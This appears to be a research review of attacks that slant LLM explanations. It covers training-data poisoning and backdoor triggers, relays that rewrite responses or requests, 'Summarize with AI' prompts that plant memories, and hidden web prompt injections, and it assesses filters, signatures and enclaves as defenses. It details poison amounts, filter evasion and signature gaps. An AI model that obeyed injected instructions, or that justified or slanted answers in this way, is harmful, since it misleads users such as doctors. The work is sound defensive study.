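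An attacker who trains a model to give a wrong answer may not need to train it to explain that answer. *Layer of Truth* (2025) gave models further training on false facts, then showed each model a question and its own false answer and asked it to explain the reasoning. Early in the poisoning, the explanations were coherent and plausible. One model explained that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus", when helium has two. This falls outside the threat model because the training changed the answer, but it shows how readily a model will justify an error it learned in training.

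### How much poisoned data is enough

An attacker seems to need only a small amount of poisoned data, and that amount does not grow much with the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

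Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. A supplier therefore can't count on a large, mostly honest dataset to weaken the effect of poisoned examples.

Explanation attacks may need more than 250 documents, because a slight change in which evidence a model mentions may be harder to learn than a crude behaviour like producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they taught a model to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Their attacks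 also need a trigger phrase in the input, so an attacker would have to get it into the doctor's notes or a retrieved document. An attack tied to a topic, like the one on Biden, avoids that step.

A small increase in the number of poisoned training examples can make an attack far more effective. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents, which are LLMs that act by calling software tools, to leak users' data when a trigger appeared. When mixed with 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 caused a leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused one in 97%. The five studies that report the number of poisoned examples all found effects with 250 or fewer, and Chaudhari and colleagues found one with only 10. The behaviours differ too much for an average to be useful, but one dishonest contributor could supply any of these amounts.

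### What access the attacker needs

**Publishing a dataset** requires no contact with the hospital or its supplier. Chaudhari and colleagues list public reasoning datasets that are each downloaded from Hugging Face between about 2,000 and 76,000 times a month, including a medical one with 6,000 monthly downloads. But the attacker has to get people to use the data and cannot choose who does. They also don't know which model the victim will train, so they cannot check beforehand that its answers will stay the same.

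An attacker may not need direct access to the training data. Developers sometimes have a strong model browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller model on the record of its actions. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in those websites and tools. The strong model followed some of them, and the smaller model learned from the record to follow the same text. This training raised the prompt injection's success rate from 17% to 100% in one test environment and from 41% to 92% in the other. The attack was designed to leak data, however. To manipulate explanations, the planted instructions would have to make the strong model adopt a way of explaining instead of taking an action.

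Publishing a finished model gives the attacker much more control. They can use as many poisoned examples as they like, compare the model's answers before and after, and release it only when the answers match. The main risk for them is that the supplier's own fine-tuning will undo the poisoning, but the evidence suggests that it often won't. After training on thousands of clean examples, the agents that Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned still leaked data in over 90% of tasks, although they had been poisoned unusually heavily. In *Thought-Transfer*, further clean training reduced the textbook's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Training on preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems reduced it more, from 60% to 51% in a smaller model, but also made that model worse at mathematics.

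A fine-tuning service lets a customer train a company's model without holding its weights. Yan and colleagues implanted behaviours in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, as did Souly and colleagues. That model is old, so these results don't show what such a service would accept today. The service trains a model for the account holder, so a stranger who pays for it gets their own poisoned model and doesn't change the hospital's. This route is therefore useful to the operator, a contractor who trains models for the operator, or someone who has stolen the operator's credentials.

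An insider at the operator could add examples to its private data or replace the model file. They could usually edit the system prompt too, which is quicker and easier to test, but training is easier to conceal. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to slant its own product may prefer poisoned training to an added instruction, because a leaked prompt or a review of the logs would expose the instruction. The firm that wants clients to believe in its own fund would have this motive.

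### What filters, records and tests catch

The most obvious defense is to screen the training data. It worked fairly well against the early attacks. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example and dropped the low-scoring ones, which removed most of the poison in most settings. The filter worked because a slanted response is a poor match for a neutral question. Poisoned reasoning between a sensible question and a correct answer gives a filter less to find:

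| Filter | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM check for logical inconsistency (Foerster and colleagues, one set of coding problems) | 64% | 44% |
| Statistical check for unusual text (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 15% | 18% |
| LLM rating of consistency (Chaudhari and colleagues, blended reasoning) | 18% | 14% |
| Best of four safety filters (Boisvert and colleagues, planted web instructions) | 69% | 0% |

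The filter in the last row gave the most encouraging result, but it was tested on data that contained an explicit malicious instruction. The same filter caught 3% of the poisoned web examples that contained only a harmless-looking trigger and a bad action. The data for an explanation attack would contain neither a malicious instruction nor a bad action.

A filter that catches most of the poisoned examples can still leave enough to divert some of the reasoning. At the rates in the first row, a filter applied to 1,000 clean examples and 210 poisoned ones, the highest dose that Foerster and colleagues used, would remove about 440 clean examples and 134 poisoned ones. That would leave 76 poisoned examples, or about 25 per link. In the tests on number problems, 20 to 30 per link diverted between 10% and 24% of the reasoning.

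Provenance records list where each dataset and model came from, usually with a digital fingerprint of each file. These experiments did not test them, but fingerprints should help against an insider or a hijacked account, because they show whether someone has swapped or edited a file since the supplier approved it. They would not help if the publisher poisoned the data before releasing it, because the poisoned file would match its fingerprint. If the poisoning were discovered later, the supplier could still use the records to find which of its models had been trained on the bad dataset.

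Standard tests of a model's behaviour are a weak check for these attacks because they mostly score answers. The models in *Thought-Transfer* passed such tests with higher scores than before. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent further with a reward for completing clean tasks. It completed about 10 percentage points more of them, but still leaked data more than 99% of the time when the trigger appeared. A reward that depends only on the outcome does not discourage behaviour that leaves the outcome unchanged, so it does not discourage attacks that change only the explanation.

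A tester therefore has to read the explanations, and has to ask about the right topic. If a share s of test cases touches the poisoned topic, and the model alters a share a of its explanations there, the chance of seeing at least one altered explanation in n cases is

1 − (1 − s·a)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the hospital's test cases involve blood clots and the model slants 40% of those explanations. A tester who reads 200 test cases has a 55% chance of seeing at least one slanted explanation, and would then have to recognise it as slanted. If the tester read 200 blood clot cases instead, about 80 would have slanted explanations, but the tester would need a reason to suspect that topic.

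Another approach is to correct the model while it is in use. Yan and colleagues tried this by adding a request to avoid bias to every prompt. The request had almost no effect on the tone of their small model, but it reduced the share of negative responses about Biden from the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo from 29% to 12%, still far above a clean model's 0.5%. Boisvert and colleagues instead tried a method that looks for traces of poisoning in the weights. The method flagged every attack, but also 97% to 100% of harmless tasks.

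Software could also check each response for reasoning that doesn't fit its answer. Foerster and colleagues cite an earlier such method that detects about 80% to 90% of backdoors but triples the cost per question. It might well catch a model that reasons about Fibonacci numbers and then answers a question about factorials. It would be little use against a coherent explanation that supports the answer given, which is what an attacker who wants people to accept a wrong answer would aim for.

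A supplier who suspects a fine-tuning dataset can check it more directly by training the model again without it and comparing the two models' explanations of the same cases. Retraining can be quick. Chaudhari and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples in about three hours and twenty minutes on four high-end processors. Differences between the explanations would not prove an attack, because honest data also changes how a model explains itself, but they would show the supplier which explanations to read. This check is not realistic for a downloaded model, because the supplier usually has no clean version to compare it with.

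## Experiments that rewrite model output in transit

Editing a finished response avoids the main difficulty of attacks through the prompt or training, which is changing the explanation without changing the answer. For example, the owner of a relay between the model and the user can leave the diagnosis "pulmonary embolism" as it is and delete the knee operation from the explanation below it.

None of the experiments below made exactly this edit. Most changed the actions a model tells software to carry out, and one changed users' questions. They still show how much control a relay has over the text and which defenses would protect an explanation.

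### Why encryption does not stop a relay

When the hospital's software sends a request through a relay, the request travels over two encrypted connections, one from the hospital to the relay and one from the relay to the model provider. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) explains that the relay decrypts the request before forwarding it over the second connection. The response comes back the same way. The relay therefore holds the text in readable form and can change the instructions, use a different model or edit the response. Encryption still keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but it doesn't stop the relay, which is a legitimate endpoint of both connections.

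Relays also alter traffic for ordinary reasons. Wu and colleagues mention converting between the formats of different providers, reusing stored responses and switching to a backup model that the customer has accepted. A difference between what the provider sent and what the hospital received therefore does not prove tampering. If a request passes through several relays, it may be clear from the response that something went wrong but not which relay was responsible.

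Other software on the way to the reader has the same power over finished text:

| Position | Who could misuse it | Whose explanations they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Its owner, or someone who breaks into it | Those of all its customers |
| The hospital's own gateway | An insider, or someone who plants code in the gateway software | Those of everyone at the hospital |
| Plug-in that processes responses | Its developer | Those of every product that installs it |
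| Browser extension | Its developer | Those of the people who installed it |
| Web interface | The supplier, or an insider there | Those of everyone who uses the product |

The extension and the web interface act on the page itself, after every encrypted connection has ended.

### Changing the action while the text stays plausible

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, studied relays that serve agents. They write a response as r = (x, c), where x is the prose that a person reads and c is the structured field that tells the agent what to do. The relay replaces c with c′, and the attack succeeds when

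exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

The first condition means the agent does something the model did not tell it to do. The second means everything the developer can inspect afterwards still looks plausible. In one example, a model fixed a bug in a web program, and the relay changed a line so that it no longer made untrusted text safe to display. The agent applied the change, the program passed its tests, and the agent reported a verified fix.

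To hide such an edit, the relay has the same model rewrite the surrounding text so that the style stays consistent.

An explanation attack does the reverse. It leaves the answer in c alone and changes the prose:

c′ = c and x′ ≠ x

This comparison assumes the product puts its answer in a structured field. If the diagnosis and the reasons arrive in one block of text, both are part of x.

Luo and colleagues tested their attack on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using a relay that they ran themselves. Their three main results count different things:

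| Test | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes for Django, a toolkit for building websites | 69.0% | Runs in which the altered fix failed a hidden security check |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | 99.7% | Solutions with the attacker's weakness, among those that passed the public tests |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of tasks for agents in ten roles | 89.1% | Tasks in which the relay redirected the agent |

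The Django figure comes from 12 bugs and 60 runs. Without an attack, 10.5% of fixes failed the security check and about 60% passed the public tests. The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed, but only 51.7% of the attacked runs passed those tests. The share that passed the tests but failed the security check is therefore between 20.7% and 51.7%.

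The 99.7% figure for APPS excludes solutions that failed the public tests. Across all tasks, the attack weakened the code in 72.6%. This is still a strong result, because the weakness was absent from the honest runs and the pass rate fell only from 65.4% to 62.4%.

On ASB, direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of tasks. Luo and colleagues warn that this rate is not directly comparable with the relay's 89.1%, because an injection has to persuade the model, which a relay doesn't need to do. The gap mainly shows that training a model to resist manipulation cannot help once someone edits its output.

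These percentages are weak evidence of how often an explanation attack would succeed. An altered action can fail for technical reasons, such as an edited program that does not run, but an altered paragraph only has to appear on the screen, and nothing in these systems would stop it. How readers would respond is an open question, and the earlier experiments on readers are better evidence about that.

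### Rewriting the explanation to match a changed action

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, also split each response into a visible explanation and an action. They wrote 400 harmful actions and had a relay insert each one into three programming tasks. In one version of the attack, the relay also rewrote the explanation so that the new action seemed to follow from it. Without added defenses, the four coding agents tested, including Claude Code and Cursor, blocked none of the inserted actions.

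This version shows that a relay can automatically rewrite an explanation as part of a working attack. But the action changed too, and Fu and colleagues state that they did not focus on changes to the explanation alone. They also did not ask people to read the results.

Rewriting may cause a noticeable delay. In Claude Code, the average turn took 22 seconds when the relay only added an action and 39 seconds when it also rewrote the explanation. These times include the agent's other work, so they only roughly indicate the delay from rewriting. A relay that only deleted the sentence about the knee operation would presumably cause almost no delay.

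Fu and colleagues also tried defending the agent with a list of approved web domains and software packages, and with a second LLM that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. The list blocked 31% to 44% of the harmful actions, and the LLM reviewers blocked 39% to 64%. Like the action monitors proposed against prompt injection, neither defense would detect a change to the explanation alone.

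The agents' built-in reviews had failed partly because the review requests passed through the same relay, which could tamper with them too. For the later test of the reviewers, the researchers connected them directly to the model providers. A hospital that asks a second model to check an explanation would also need to connect directly to that model's provider.

Filters that examine the content of a response also did poorly in Luo and colleagues' tests. The best one, which looks for statistically unusual text, caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. An explanation that a model has rewritten in its own style would probably look just as normal to this filter.

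### Signing the action but not the prose

Because an altered response can look normal, Luo and colleagues propose checking where it came from. Their defense, sign-c, uses digital signatures. The provider's side signs data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the data has changed since. It works in four steps:

1. A gateway in front of the model reduces the response to its actions. It keeps the calls to other programs, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. The paper calls this reduction κ.
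2. The gateway computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the reduced response and another of the reduced request. It signs both, together with the session s and the turn t.
3. The relay forwards the response and the signature.
4. A small program on the user's side, called a shim, repeats the calculation on what it received. It passes the action to the agent only if the result matches the signature.

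The signed data is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where q is the request and H is the hash function. A relay could try to remove the signature altogether, so the shim keeps a record of which routes must be signed and rejects unsigned responses on those routes.

The reduction in the first step lets an honest relay reorder fields or change the spacing without invalidating the signature. In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response. It accepted all the unaltered coding responses and all 694 clean responses from AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks. These tests did not cover relays that reassemble streamed text or convert between providers' formats, so the false-rejection rate could be higher in practice. The median delay was 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to respond.

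Luo and colleagues leave the prose out of b, so the signature does not cover it. They list this among the limitations of their design. Suppose the hospital's model records its diagnosis through a call to another program and writes its explanation as ordinary text. If the relay deletes the knee operation from the explanation, x becomes x′, but s, t, q and c stay the same. The shim computes the same b, so the signature is still valid, and the doctor would receive an authenticated diagnosis with an altered explanation.

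This also weakens the objection that a dishonest relay owner could just change the answer. Once the shim rejects any altered diagnosis, the owner can still edit the explanation. If the screen marked the diagnosis as verified, the doctor might reasonably assume that the mark covered the explanation too.

The signature protects even less if the model writes the diagnosis as ordinary text. The reduced response then contains no diagnosis, so the relay could change both the answer and the explanation.

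There seem to be two fairly simple ways to close the gap. The first is an optional part of sign-c that encrypts the body of each message between the gateway and the shim, leaving only routing details such as the model's name readable. The relay could no longer read the explanation, and because the encryption detects changes, an altered message should fail to decrypt. The paper presents this layer as a privacy measure and does not test whether it protects prose. The 2.97 milliseconds already include the encryption.

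The second is to have the model return its explanation as an argument of the same call that records the diagnosis. The signature covers the arguments, so it should then cover the explanation. But the shim would reject the diagnosis whenever an honest relay changed the wording even slightly, such as by removing a patient's name.

### Protecting the whole response

Signing the complete response is unreliable because honest relays often change its form. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a signature over the exact bytes failed when a relay reordered a field. Extending the signature to the prose caused false rejections whenever a relay reformatted the response.

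In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a way to sign the whole response, including the prose, while allowing for some of these changes. AEX first converts the response to a standard form that removes differences in spacing, field order and how numbers are written, then hashes and signs the result.

Streamed responses are harder because the text arrives in pieces. AEX hashes each piece and combines the hash with those of all the pieces before it:

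chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its position, and ‖ means joining the two values. If a relay changes, drops or reorders any piece, the final value changes. It also changes if the relay merges "recent knee" and "operation" into one piece, even though the doctor would read the same words.

Guan deals with this by having trusted relays declare their changes. A relay that merges two pieces signs a receipt that links the original output to the new one, and the client decides which relays' receipts to accept. A receipt shows who changed the response, but Guan acknowledges that it does not show whether the change was correct or reasonable. A trusted relay could therefore delete the knee operation and issue a valid receipt. The hospital would know that this relay had altered the response, but not necessarily how. Guan tested AEX with simulated services, so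 it is unclear how well it would work with the variety of real relays.

Both sign-c and AEX normally need the model provider to take part. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restricting the relay itself. Its relay, AEGIS, handles readable text only inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. Before sending anything, a program on the client's side checks that the attestation matches the version of the code the client has approved.

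The enclave then forwards the request unchanged and returns the response byte for byte, including the explanation. The relay's owner can still choose which provider account to use and bill for the tokens. Xie and colleagues mainly tested attacks that alter actions or steal secrets, all of which AEGIS blocked. They separately checked that whole responses came through unchanged. The relay added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request.

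The protected connection also lets the doctor safely read each piece of text as it arrives. If the response had only a single signature at the end, she might read an altered explanation before the check failed.

AEGIS gives up some of the convenience of a relay because the enclave does not convert formats or filter text. The client also has to trust the hardware and someone's review of the code. At 851 lines, the code is short enough to review, but a reviewer could still miss faults. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version, one AI coding agent found all ten and another found eight.

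*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a more flexible enclave that can switch between approved models and providers. At the end, it signs a record that links the complete response to the route it used.

The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Protects the explanation | Needs the provider's help | Lets the relay reformat responses |
|---|---|---|---|
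| sign-c, signature only | No | Yes | Yes, at least field order and spacing |
| sign-c with encryption | Probably | Yes | Only the parts left readable |
| AEX | Yes, except from relays the client trusts | Usually | Yes, with signed receipts for larger changes |
| AEGIS | Yes | No | No |

All of these checks end at the client's software, which in the hospital example might be on the supplier's server. A browser extension or the supplier's own interface code could still change the explanation between there and the doctor's screen. If the hospital kept the authenticated original, an investigator could at least compare it with a screenshot.

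### Altering the question

A relay can also leave the response alone and change the request. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o, on questions from three general-knowledge datasets. For each model, they kept only the questions that it had answered correctly. An intermediary then added one of three things to the question:

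| Addition to the question | Average share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| An instruction to answer incorrectly | 55.3% |
| A false statement about the subject | 42.9% |
| An unrelated fact | 26.3% |

The instruction worked best on GPT-4o-mini, which then gave wrong answers 85.3% of the time. GPT-4o was much less affected by false statements and still answered 75% to 93% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset.

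The attack counts as successful only if the answer becomes wrong, so these figures do not measure explanation attacks. They do suggest that altering the question, like other forms of prompt injection, is poorly suited to attacks that must leave the answer unchanged. Even an unrelated fact was followed by a wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, although variation between runs may explain some of these errors.

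A relay that can edit the response directly has little reason to risk changing the answer in this way.

The main reason to alter the question is that the response may be better protected. Fastowski and colleagues argue that companies often verify responses but leave requests unsigned. If the relay changes the doctor's question, the provider will sign a genuine response to the altered question, and checking only the response will not reveal the change.

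The newer designs try to prevent this. AEGIS forwards the request unchanged, and AEX can link the signature to the request the client sent. In sign-c, the signed data includes a hash of the request, and the shim also signs the request. It is less clear whether this protects everything the doctor typed, because the paper defines κ to keep only program calls and the reason the model stopped.

Fastowski and colleagues also tried to detect altered questions from the model's uncertainty, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words in its answer. Detectors built for one type of alteration had average AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, and a detector for all three types did worse. The method relies on the model becoming less certain when someone tampers with its input, so it would not detect a relay that edits the explanation after the model has written it.

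## Measurements of relays and web content in use

In the relay experiments described so far, the researchers ran the relays themselves, so the results show what a dishonest relay could do but not how often real ones do it. Two studies from 2026 tested relays open to the public. Other researchers searched links and web pages for hidden instructions to AI assistants.

### Relays that inserted malicious code

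Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays. They bought access to 28 of them from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected the other 400, which were free, from public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how they tested each one:

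1. They registered an account with the relay.
2. They connected a coding agent to it and gave the agent tasks that involved running commands, installing software and editing files.
3. They carried out every tool call that came back, inside an isolated test environment, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
4. They had a second AI agent review the suspicious runs and class each one as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

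They also passed decoy secrets through the relays. These were Amazon cloud credentials that would reveal any later use, and the private key to a small cryptocurrency wallet.

| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The relay put malicious code in tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a decoy cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
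| Someone emptied the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

A relay counted toward the first row only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. One of the two conditional relays began tampering only after the first 50 requests. The other tampered only when an agent was working on a Rust or Go project and running commands without asking for approval. The tests would have missed any relay whose condition they never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

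The figures do not show that paying for a relay makes it more or less safe. One in 28 is 3.6% and eight in 400 is 2%, but with only 28 paid relays, a 95% interval for the 3.6% runs from about 0.1% to 18%.

Customers may also depend on relays they have never heard of, because one relay can forward requests to another. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people began sending users' traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or computers. In 401 of these sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A hospital that had vetted its relay might not know about a second one behind it, whose owner could rewrite explanations just as easily.

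### Relays that differed from the official service

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. They found candidates through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, then chose services that individuals could join through an English-language site and pay for by credit card or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price, nine about the same and one more.

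To look for malicious additions, the researchers sent each relay up to 50 requests per model for code or set-up instructions, and sent the same requests to the official services. Automated screens searched the responses for misleading package names, unexpected web addresses, dangerous commands and encoded text, and two authors read every match in context. The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Over the two rounds, they confirmed no injections in 3,332 relay responses. The screens produced 107 matches, 16 of them in official responses, but all were harmless.

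Other checks did find problems. Wu and colleagues asked 25 questions about each model's knowledge and abilities, five times each, and compared the relay's accuracy with the official service's. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten as different from the official service on at least one model. The gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some differences in accuracy were large, though, and one low-price relay's Claude Opus 5 got 41% of answers right, against 100% for the official model.

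A relay may score badly because it secretly uses a cheaper model, but added instructions or different settings can also lower its score. Three of the nine flagged services were no longer flagged in the second round, while two others were newly flagged. A relay can also score well despite sending some questions to a cheaper model. In simulations where OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the questions meant for Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

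In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled tool use. All 30 calls named a dummy tool that the researchers had included, and 24 came from one relay. No such calls appeared in the second round. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relay, the model or a conversion between formats had produced the calls.

The most interesting result for explanation attacks is that five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same requests. For one question to Astra, the official count was 36 tokens, but three relays reported about 4,400. Wu and colleagues note that a fixed surplus of this kind is consistent with a hidden system prompt, which could tell the model how to present its reasons. The surplus could also come from a coding tool's standard instructions or from inflated accounting. One relay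 billed the customer for the extra tokens.

All five of these relays were also flagged for their answers in both rounds, so if they added hidden prompts, the prompts may have affected the answers too. But one relay reported about 4,200 extra tokens for Astra in the second round, when its accuracy almost matched the official model's. A hidden prompt that manipulates explanations could produce this pattern, but so could a harmless prompt or false token counts.

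### Why the two results are compatible

Finding no injections at 20 relays does not contradict finding them at nine of 428. If 2.1% of all relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time:

(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

However, the samples were not random and came from different parts of the market. Most of Liu and colleagues' relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the great majority were free. Wu and colleagues excluded services that accepted only cryptocurrency or lacked an English interface. A business that accepts credit cards is presumably easier to trace and has more to lose from a scandal.

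The two studies also sent different kinds of requests. Liu and colleagues used an agent that ran commands and handled secrets, so a dishonest relay had something to gain. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests and never executed anything. A relay that only rewrites an agent's tool calls would have had little or nothing to rewrite in their test, and one that waits for an unattended Rust project would probably not have acted either. A relay that waits for 50 requests before attacking might not have escaped notice, since the full test involved up to 185 requests per relay for each model, but this depends on the order of the requests.

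Adding the results would not give a meaningful rate, because Liu and colleagues' figure is a number of relays and the 3,332 is a number of responses. Suppose a relay tampers with one response in 1,000. If Liu and colleagues caught it, their total would rise by one relay. Wu and colleagues, who screened an average of about 167 responses per relay, would have about an 85% chance of receiving no altered response from it. They calculate an upper limit of 0.09% for confirmed injections per response, but this limit assumes that the responses are independent and does not measure the share of relays that are dishonest. They also warn against pooling their rates with those from agent studies.

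### What a test of altered explanations would need

Neither study looked for altered explanations. Liu and colleagues counted changes to tool calls, so their count would not include a relay that rewrote only prose. Most of Wu and colleagues' screens covered only code blocks, and the one that also covered prose looked for encoded text. Their accuracy scores depended on whether the answer was right, and the sheets they used to review answers left out the model's reasoning. Both studies would have missed a relay that deleted the knee operation from the doctor's paragraph but kept the diagnosis.

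A suitable test would start with paired requests, as Wu and colleagues' test did. Researchers would send the same medical cases to the relay and the official service at about the same time, with the same settings, and keep the pairs in which the diagnoses matched. They would then compare how often the explanations from each mention particular evidence, such as the operation.

Testing a relay for altered explanations would also require two sets of official responses, because explanations vary even without interference. If the share of explanations that mention the operation differs by five percentage points between the official sets, a five-point difference at the relay is weak evidence of tampering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no dedicated comparison between official sets, so they do not know how often a relay would gain or lose a flag by chance. This baseline matters even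 more for explanations, which can vary in far more ways than short factual answers.

The number of responses needed to detect a relay's interference depends on how often it interferes. Suppose official explanations mention the operation 90% of the time. If a relay deletes it from a fifth of the responses that mention it, the doctor sees it 72% of the time. About 75 responses from each source would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the relay deletes it from only 2% of those responses, they would need about 4,700 from each source. A relay that acts only on a few topics, or only in long conversations, would be even harder to detect.

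Even a clear difference would not prove that the relay had edited the text, because a cheaper model or a hidden prompt could also produce different explanations. To tell these causes apart, researchers need the provider's original response. A provider's signature over the whole response would show whether the text had changed. If the relay uses the customer's own account with the provider, the provider's logs might contain the original. But a relay that secretly instructs the model to leave out evidence harms the doctor as much as one that deletes it afterwards.

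### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The evidence about web content is closer to explanation attacks, because some of it concerns which sources an assistant trusts and cites. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button links to the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Assistants with a memory feature can carry that instruction into later conversations, so one click could influence responses weeks later.

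Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to do this. The prompts came from 31 real companies promoting themselves, in fields such as health, finance and law. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners add the buttons easily.

The prompts targeted both recommendations and their justification. Of the six examples Microsoft lists together, five are requests to treat a company as a source of information or citations, and one promotes a company's service as the leading choice for planning events. Other prompts planted whole passages of marketing text in the assistant's memory. A preferred source can change an explanation while the answer stays the same. The doctor's assistant might still suggest a blood clot but cite a private clinic's blog instead of a national guideline. The diagnosis could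 also change if the assistant starts to rely on the blog. None of the six examples includes anything to prevent this, and a company that wants customers would presumably welcome a change in the recommendation.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many later responses changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who chooses a cloud supplier on a manipulated assistant's advice is invented.

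The buttons may also get around some defenses against indirect prompt injection, such as training a model to distrust retrieved documents, because the instruction arrives in the user's own message. Users can protect themselves by checking where a button leads before they click and by deleting memories they do not recognise.

### Scans for hidden instructions

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched web pages themselves for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection.

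This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. Searches of two databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

Most of these had nothing to do with persuading readers. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, tried to make AI systems produce nonsense or stop working, and many others tried to prevent them from reusing content or to expose automated visitors. About 10% of the total (1,521 injections on 139 hosts) aimed to improve the reputation of a product, source or person:

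| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 | Mainly the recommendation |
| Make the AI cite a source | 542 | 2 | Mainly the justification |
| Obtain a positive review | 502 | 85 | Both |
| Insert links to a website | 346 | 10 | Unclear |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 23 | The recommendation |

(An injection can have more than one purpose. Khodayari and colleagues did not record which part of a response each one targeted, so the last column is inferred from the purpose.)

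Almost all of the second row, which looks like the best match for an explanation attack, seems to come from one website that repeated the same text on 540 pages. That text also told the AI to distrust every other source, which could easily change its answer. The 502 attempts to obtain positive reviews are spread over more hosts, so they are better evidence of a common practice. They resemble the hidden instructions in research papers, which could change both the rating and the criticism.

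Across all purposes, about 87% of the injections were invisible to visitors, either because browsers never display that part of the page or because the text was tiny, covered or the same colour as the background. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 attempts, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the page was reduced to plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, while commercial models followed 0.6% over all formats.

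These rates are reassuring about blunt commands but less so about subtle changes to an explanation. The researchers counted an injection as successful when the model followed its instruction instead of summarising the page, so a normal summary that had become slightly more favourable to a product might not have counted. The 100 injections also covered every purpose, and the paper does not report a separate rate for those about reputation.

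Google published a similar study in April 2026, based on several monthly editions of Common Crawl with 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google searched the pages for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. It also found businesses trying to get AI assistants to promote them, but does not say how many. It reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, so the rise is not evidence that more websites are trying to sway recommendations.

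Google also found website owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, which it treats as harmless. A hospital might reasonably do the same so that summaries of its advice page include a warning. Attacks use the same technique, so a scan cannot identify an explanation attack just by finding a hidden instruction. Someone also has to judge what the instruction asks for and who benefits from it.

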